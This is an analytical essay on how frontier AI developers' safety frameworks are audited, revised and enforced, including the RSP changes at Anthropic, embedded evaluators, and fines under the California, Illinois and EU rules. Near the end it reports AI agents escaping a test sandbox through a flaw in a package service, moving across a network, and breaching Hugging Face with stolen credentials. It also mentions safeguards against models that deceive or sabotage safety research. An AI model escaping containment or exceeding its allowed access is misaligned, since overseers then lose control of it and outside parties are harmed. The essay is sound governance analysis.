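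Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, which would lower the rate from 29% to about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and those factories could no longer count on a false report.

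The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Re-checks do less good if factories can still choose a lenient auditor, and a higher fee does little if nobody checks the work. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They caution that the results may not carry over to other industries. Truthful auditors also cannot report on factories that avoid audits, and each year roughly 30% of the factories filed none.

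### What the AI laws adopt

American legislators have adopted very little of the Gujarat system.

| Feature | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor | No | No | No, but the developer must choose a licensed one |
| Payment from a central fund | No | No | No |
| Routine random re-checks | No | No | No, but officials can order a repeat assessment |
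| Reward for accuracy | No | No | No, but a verifier can lose its licence if it misses a serious failure |

In Illinois, the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result of the audit, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent a direct bribe, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year in profit from each client, and a critical report carries a 50% chance of losing that client. Reporting a problem then costs the firm $500,000 on average. Now suppose a regulator re-checks 20% of audits and bans any firm that hid a problem. For a firm with 15 clients, the expected cost of hiding a problem is 20% × $15 million = $3 million, so the firm does better by reporting it. For a firm with one client, the expected cost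 is only 20% × $1 million = $200,000, so the firm does better by hiding it. To change that, the regulator would have to re-check more than half of that firm's audits or take away the developer's power to dismiss the firm. With only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, many AI auditors would be in the position of the one-client firm.

Re-checking is also harder for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could take the same reading with the same equipment. For AI, a second team can repeat a count of monitored traffic, and usually a test of compliance, but if two teams disagree about whether a framework is adequate, no measurement can settle it. Credit ratings are also judgements, and evidence suggests that payment matters there too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their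 ratings was wider when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually got access to a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testers who receive only the model cannot examine those procedures.

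Apollo's main example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. The two groups' report in late August revealed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, though they called their investigation "brief". On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised wider access for outside evaluators. This followed broader public alarm about AI safety and a similar move by Anthropic, so the promise can't be attributed to the report alone.

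METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports were closer to a check of adequacy than of compliance, because METR tested the company's reasoning and criticized the February report's conclusion about automated research.

In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This takes some of the choice away from the managers under review, as random assignment did in Gujarat, though the Trust is still part of Anthropic's governance. Anthropic did not say whether METR's criticism prompted the change.

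On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch story, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

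METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

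On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

All these placements are only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether they will change what the companies do. They are also voluntary. The companies signed a White House accord committing them to use independent evaluators, but each still negotiates what its evaluators may see.

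### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator learns a great deal from talking to staff. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers, but warn that employees may censor themselves. A dispute at OpenAI has made this worry more concrete.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

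OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, the company also said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI has not published the details.

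The researchers think OpenAI used these reasons as a pretext. Korbak says the company told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for looking at an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access.

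The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company must be able to punish an employee who leaks secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not explaining a dismissal. Mowshowitz accepts this in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of earlier disputes at OpenAI. METR was among the assessors OpenAI signed in November, so the fear that the company would use the case to drop METR has not come true.

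The case could discourage staff from speaking to evaluators, whichever account is correct, because an employee who does not know what counts as a violation is safest saying nothing. The three researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

A law could set such rules for every developer. The FRONTIER Act gives auditors and verifiers access to a developer's personnel, records and systems. The Illinois act mentions only "materials", so a developer could argue that the auditor has no right to interview anyone. Illinois protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the act (National Law Review, 2026), but that protection may not cover an engineer who tells an auditor that a monitor often misses things.

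### Whether there are enough auditors

Some security specialists doubt that a small team is enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government inspectors who work permanently inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks have whole teams of inspectors with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. A team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some areas unexamined.

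Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest reply in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They accept there are too few auditors and propose increasing the number through accreditation, legal protection for good-faith auditing, and partnerships between organisations with different skills. Homewood and colleagues likewise suggest pairing a large accounting firm with a specialist AI evaluator. That seems workable for checking compliance, because accountants are used to testing whether a company follows its own procedures. It helps less with checking whether those procedures are adequate, because that requires skill in judging AI risk, which is scarce.

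Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level requires more access and a view of the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audits required by a law passed today would therefore be better at catching mistakes than deliberate deception.

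Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could supply these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market growing. The shortage also concentrates the work in a few organisations. METR helped investigate OpenAI's agents, reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports, and now evaluates both companies from the inside. If its methods miss a problem, the outside checks on both companies could miss it too.

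### Keeping secrets from leaking

An auditor with deep access could leak a developer's secrets or give thieves another way in. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But they argue that banks and cloud providers manage the same risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviewers may also find weaknesses that the developer had missed.

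This reply is fairly convincing, but the precautions can weaken the audit. Illinois lets a developer forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. An auditor could then struggle to compare thousands of pages or show later how it reached its conclusion. The FRONTIER Act handles this better for verifiers because it requires security rules to be narrowly tailored and requires the verifier to report any material limit on what it could see.

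### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but a harsh report could put its joint business with Anthropic at risk, as well as its evaluation fee.

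Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards yet for funding outside reviews, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This keeps reviewers from depending financially on the developer they review, but it limits the amount of checking to what donors will fund.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since 2002. They discuss the risks of having companies pay their own auditors, and the alternatives, in an appendix, and call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on those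 companies. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere, including the 2002 US reform, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

The auditing system tested in Gujarat is an alternative, at least for checking truth and compliance. New York already makes large developers share the cost of its AI office. A state could use a similar levy to pay auditors, decide which developers they audit, and have a second team repeat part of each audit without warning. A second team can't prove a first team's judgment of adequacy wrong, so for adequacy the state could have two teams judge the same framework separately and make both publish their reasons.

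## Reviewing and revising objectives

A regulator learns from an outside check what a developer's plans are on that day. A few months later the developer may have a more capable model, and an objective that suited the old one may be too lax or address the wrong danger. The duty therefore needs rules on when a developer must reconsider its objectives and how far it may change them.

### Fixed dates and triggers

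A fixed interval is easy to enforce because anyone can see when a review is late. It also catches gradual change, such as the modifications that made the Nimrod dangerous over several decades. But a serious problem may appear the week after a review, so laws also require an early review after certain events, called triggers. The release of a new model is a trigger everyone can see. But a regulator hears about most incidents only if the developer notices and reports them, and a jump in capability may be visible only to the people running the tests.

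Nuclear regulators in Britain, France and many other countries require a periodic safety review of each power plant about every ten years, the interval the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends. The operator compares the whole plant with both current standards and the standards it was built to, and examines how ageing and past modifications have affected it. Regulators inspect plants between reviews, and accidents can prompt extra reviews. After Fukushima in 2011, European countries put all their reactors through "stress tests". The United States has no ten-year requirement and relies on continuous inspection and changes to particular rules.

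A ten-year review interval suits a nuclear reactor that may run for 60 years with the same vessel. The state AI laws and the EU Code require developers to review their frameworks every year, which is more frequent but still slow for this industry. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. The company also released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 less than two months apart that autumn. If it had reviewed its framework on 1 July and then waited a year, it would have trained at least three new models before the next review.

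METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a yearly review covers almost as much progress as a review every two years used to.

A trigger tied to progress would adjust automatically. From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines extra computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of improvements made after pretraining. To illustrate what doubling the rate of progress means, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) compares a ninefold yearly rise in effective compute with an 81-fold one. A fourfold rise would take

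ln 4 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years, or 7.6 months, at the slower rate, and
ln 4 ÷ ln 81 ≈ 0.32 years, or 3.8 months, at the faster one.

Frequent reviews can lower the quality of testing, however. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late and says it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

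Capability-based triggers can also fire late. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

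Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements arrive late, but outsiders then need to see the forecast. Anthropic has redacted some of its forecasts, so readers cannot judge the basis for its announcement.

Fixed dates and triggers work best together, because the fixed date limits the damage if a developer misses a trigger or chooses not to recognise it. Anthropic uses both. Besides its regular Risk Reports, it promises a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model it releases, and one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The company decides what is significant. Its list of events that require an early analysis does not include incidents, which can wait for the next Risk Report. For example, the gap in the contractors' filters ended in April, but Anthropic did not raise its rating for biological weapons until August.

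### When success raises the next target

Suppose a developer must fix serious jailbreaks within 20 days and could fix them in 8. If the regulator will base next year's limit on this year's performance, the developer has a reason to take 19 days. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman modelled it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980).

In Weitzman's model, a firm earns a reward b for each unit by which it beats its target, and the next target rises by a share λ of the amount by which the firm beat the last one. An extra unit of performance earns b now but makes every later target harder to beat. If r is the interest rate between one review and the next, the extra unit is worth only

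b × r ÷ (r + λ)

to the firm. With a yearly review, an interest rate of 10% and a λ of 40%, this is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20% of b. A firm that appears to earn $1 million for an improvement really gains $200,000, so it will skip any improvement that costs more than that.

Revising targets less often weakens the effect. If the regulator reset the target every five years, the interest rate over the period between reviews would be about 61%, and the firm would keep 0.61 ÷ 1.01, or 60%, of the reward. But a fast-changing technology needs frequent reviews. A regulator could reduce this conflict by reviewing the risks often but tightening targets on a schedule announced in advance. It could also base each developer's target on what the others achieve, though with only five to ten frontier developers, they might all learn to hold back.

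A developer that sets its own targets has little reason to fear the ratchet effect, in which meeting one target leads to a harder one, because nobody else will impose the next target. Anthropic, for example, met its jailbreak goal almost three months early. With voluntary objectives, the greater danger is that developers will weaken them during reviews.

### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

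Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and has since revised it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment on 24 February.

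| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards were inadequate | Promised only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing protections against misuse and theft (ASL-3) | Required | Kept |
| Defences against theft by states | Required at a later capability level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Automated research | A model able to do an entry-level researcher's job required a written case that Anthropic had made the risks acceptable | One higher threshold, with a comparable case recommended to the industry |
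| Kinds of risk | Included radiological and nuclear weapons | Dropped those two and added sabotage by AI models |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a roughly yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures.

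Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a careful company gains little by stopping while others continue. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also found it "overly rigid" to list the controls that future models would need. Another argument is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

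Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, began with a rather negative view of the revision but came to see it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and pause, keep the pledge and use an exception to avoid pausing, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last because using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models that only employees use.

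They still object that a pause would have been a credible warning because of the sacrifice involved, whereas a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies continuing will not get the same reaction. They add that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting, and that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation at the time. They suggest easy promises it could have made regardless of its rivals, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals.

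### Whether it broke a promise

Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the old rule in practice, but says it "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". He thinks this makes it harder for the company to cooperate with other developers and governments, because they have less reason to believe its future promises.

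Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that earlier versions already contained an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

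This defence is correct about the text, but the exception was in a footnote, while the commitment appeared without conditions in the opening lines. Williams and Freund say that many readers took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. The charge of a broken promise is therefore fair given what the company led people to expect, even if it stayed within its own rules. A practical lesson for legislators is to require developers to state any exception next to the promise it qualifies.

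### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

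Those conditions allow a large fall in protection. If a rival blocked 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to blocking 65% and still be more protective than the rival, though seven times as many dangerous requests would get through. The only remaining constraint would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. OpenAI could argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway, but this is less convincing if the rival's model is weaker or has few users.

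Anthropic's current clauses work in the opposite direction, because the company starts from its own modest plans and promises more only if it has evidence about others. If it is clearly ahead in developing a "highly capable" model, roughly one that meets the automated research threshold, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will also match their overall protection.

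Anthropic's promise to match its competitors applies only if all of them are careful. It would not apply if four were careful and one was not, or if Anthropic could not find out what a secretive rival was doing, which is likely. OpenAI needs evidence before it lowers its safeguards, whereas Anthropic needs evidence before it must raise its own beyond what it had planned. Uncertainty therefore favours caution at OpenAI but lets Anthropic be less careful. Separately, if a competitor has a significantly better individual safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it need not delay a model to do so.

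Such clauses are much harder to justify among companies bound by the same law. If legislators allow an exception for foreign competition, a regulator should decide when it applies and for how long, because each developer has an interest in finding that its rivals are careless.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July, tightening some parts and loosening others. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews, and version 3.4 requires the company to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. But version 3.4 guarantees the unredacted report only to at least 200 employees, whereas all regular-clearance staff received it before. Anthropic said some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

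The threshold for automated research changed most often. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold and kept only the higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, the company clarified that "progress" referred to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers.

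In July, Anthropic addressed a harder case, in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as it did in earlier years, but would have grown only threefold without AI's help. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, yet the overall trend is unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating.

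That reasoning is defensible, but a company that redefines a threshold while its models are approaching it invites suspicion. According to Zinner, METR's reviewers used the private version of the August Risk Report to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that the threshold requires. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the later evidence showed that it had.

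Anthropic's announcement in November counts against the view that it was simply moving the threshold out of reach. But the company said it was still "evaluating the implications", and it is unclear which safeguards now apply. Its policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but the announcement concerned the overall pace of research and expected future models. Anthropic does not consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold. If a company can meet a threshold without any particular model meeting it, its policy should list the consequences of that case separately.

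Anthropic has since become more cautious in practice than its policy requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models, and adopted a 14-day wait before new models help to improve later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company is also considering revising its policy again to preserve human control over AI development. These steps show that a company can still slow down after dropping a pledge to pause, but they are voluntary, and Anthropic could reverse them as easily as it adopted them.

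### How Anthropic closed its goals

Anthropic records revisions to the Roadmap separately, in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). By 19 October, this record listed four goals as completed and one, on alignment, as retired. The company replaced its completed policy goal with two new ones.

Anthropic's project on extreme security shows how much judgement the word "completed" can involve. The company planned to finish the initial phase by 15 May, then postponed it to 30 September to move staff to other security work. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" the project's substantive parts. It had built test environments and listed the controls it would need, but had not focused on the physical security that the original description included. The label is reasonable because the initial phase required only an inventory and a preliminary analysis, but a reader who saw only the label would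 think the company had done more than it had.

Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot carry it out. This is a good principle, but whether a revision follows it depends on the company's motive. Anthropic said it postponed the security project because other work would improve safety more, and outsiders cannot easily test that explanation.

### What a rule against weakening would cost

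A law that forbade developers to weaken any objective would also stop them from correcting mistaken ones. Anthropic's early policy would have required stronger safeguards once a model reached a specified ability to copy itself and operate independently. The company later concluded that this level of ability did not require them, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. Under a strict rule, it would have had to spend money and scarce security staff on safeguards it no longer considered necessary. A developer that could never correct such an error would also write vaguer objectives.

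It can also be hard to tell whether a change weakens an objective. In May, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons to cover only models able to replace scarce experts. But it also broadened the threshold to include weapons comparable to COVID-19, where the old version covered only damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. A model that replaced an expert in designing a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross only the new threshold.

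A workable rule would let a developer replace an objective if it argued in writing that the new set of objectives protects the public at least as well. The old objective would stay in force until the regulator accepted the argument. The regulator could also approve a reduction in protection if the evidence showed that the objective had been a mistake. Waiting for approval would keep some bad objectives in force for a few extra weeks. The workload looks manageable, since even ten developers revising their policies five times a year would produce about one case a week.

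### Thirty days to explain

California's duty to justify a material change within 30 days is much lighter. It helps against quiet changes because it puts the company's reasons on record, where critics can respond to them. It would probably improve the conduct of developers that explain less than Anthropic does.

The 30-day deadline for justifying a change is too weak a check on revisions. A change can take effect before anyone outside the company has read the reasons for it, and no official can reject them. The deadline is also long compared with how often developers can revise. Anthropic's versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 took effect 27 days apart, so a developer on that schedule could lawfully justify one version after the next had replaced it. The company also judges first whether a change is material, and a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

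The duty to justify changes may not apply to the promises that people argue about. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate documents to meet legal requirements such as SB 53. It could therefore weaken the policy without having to justify the change under California law, as long as it didn't change the separate framework.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which it explained on the day of publication, sooner than the law requires. The NRC, by contrast, had to publish its plan to replace "as low as reasonably achievable" as a proposal, so that people could object before it took effect. A regulator would have time to intervene if developers had to give similar notice of any change that might weaken their frameworks and keep the old version in force until the notice period ended.

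## Enforcing the duty

A developer can breach this kind of duty by publishing nothing, making a false statement, departing from its own framework, or setting an objective too weak to protect the public. The US state laws punish the first three but not the fourth.

### What counts as a breach

| Breach | California | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing or sending nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes, including refusing information that the Commission requests |
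| Making a false statement | Yes, unless it was reasonable and in good faith | Yes | Yes, if the developer misinforms the Commission |
| Departing from its own framework | Yes | Yes, once the framework duties begin in 2028 | Not in itself, but it may point to a breach of the AI Act |
| Setting an inadequate objective | No | No | Possibly, under the duty to mitigate systemic risk |

The penalty section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also covers failing to report a critical safety incident. The section requires published documents to be "compliant", so a developer whose framework left out the security of model weights would breach the law. But the law prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

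Legislators added the good-faith defence while narrowing the bill to satisfy its opponents. The defence applies only to statements, so a company that reasonably but wrongly believed it had followed its framework, and said so, could still owe a penalty for departing from it.

California's penalty section sets fines only for large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have some duties.

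New York's act shares most of California's wording. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists failing to publish documents and making misleading statements among the grounds for a fine in Illinois.

The EU has a broader basis for penalties. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, so a developer can defend itself by showing that it took proper care. A developer with a very weak safety objective could be fined for failing to mitigate systemic risk.

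### How much the fines would hurt

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation. In Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

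| Maximum fine | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Illinois, later violations: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| EU: 3%, or €15 million if higher | At least 3% | 3%, or $300 million |

A company with $10 billion in revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. Suppose it could launch a model a week earlier by skipping a promised safeguard, and would make an extra $20 million in profit. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. If it had only a one in four chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed

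$20 million ÷ 25% = $80 million.

The EU's maximum would be enough. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, which would not.

These figures assume a single violation, but SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a developer ran a model for 90 days without a safeguard, a court might count one violation and fine the developer up to $1 million, or count one for each day and fine it up to $90 million. How the court counts violations matters more here than whether the maximum for each is $1 million or $10 million.

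Developers that break their commitments may have little chance of being caught. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify that developers keep their commitments. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 gives whistleblowers fairly strong protection. If a safety employee shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it would not have covered the roughly 50,000 contractors on the platforms where Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off.

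### Why vague promises are safer to make

A developer that promises more can be caught breaking more. Imagine that a careful developer makes 20 specific promises, such as checking every alarm from its monitors within 24 hours, and has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a year. A careless developer makes four vague promises, such as taking "appropriate" security measures. It has a 1% chance of doing something that a court would treat as a breach of each. If the state catches every breach and imposes a $1 million fine, the expected yearly cost is

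careful developer: 20 × 5% × $1 million = $1 million
careless developer: 4 × 1% × $1 million = $40,000.

The careful developer pays 25 times as much as the careless one. Neither amount matters much to a company with billions in revenue, so bad publicity and lawsuits probably give developers more reason to be vague than California's fines do. Raising the fines to $10 million per breach would change that, because the careful developer would then expect to pay $9.6 million a year more than the careless one.

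A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by weakening it first. For example, if it promised to check alarms within 24 hours and no longer can, it can change the text to "promptly" and publish its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has described SB 53 as requiring little more than that a company adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and not violate it before changing it.

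### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Johnston's group made the first prominent allegation that a developer had broken SB 53, about a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's framework, which means it could help cause significant harm.

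The Midas Project argued that the framework required special safeguards against such a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model. Based on its tests and the views of its internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

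This defence succeeds only if OpenAI is right about both the wording and the model's lack of autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project questioned whether OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

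OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to carry out a hidden plan. The timing is harder to defend. OpenAI clarified the requirement only when it released the model, and a company has a strong reason at that point to resolve any ambiguity in favour of release.

Courts often read unclear wording in an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. A legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards or amend its framework before the release. The rule would help less with a promise to take "appropriate" measures, because the word has no clear stricter meaning for a court to choose.

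California's attorney general has not said whether the state investigated. The office told Fortune, which published Nolan's article, that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated test environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models escaped.

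The sandbox's only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing.

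KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The Assembly committee notes that legislators narrowed some of them to events that actually cause harm. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents without having to report it, if the damage was small enough.

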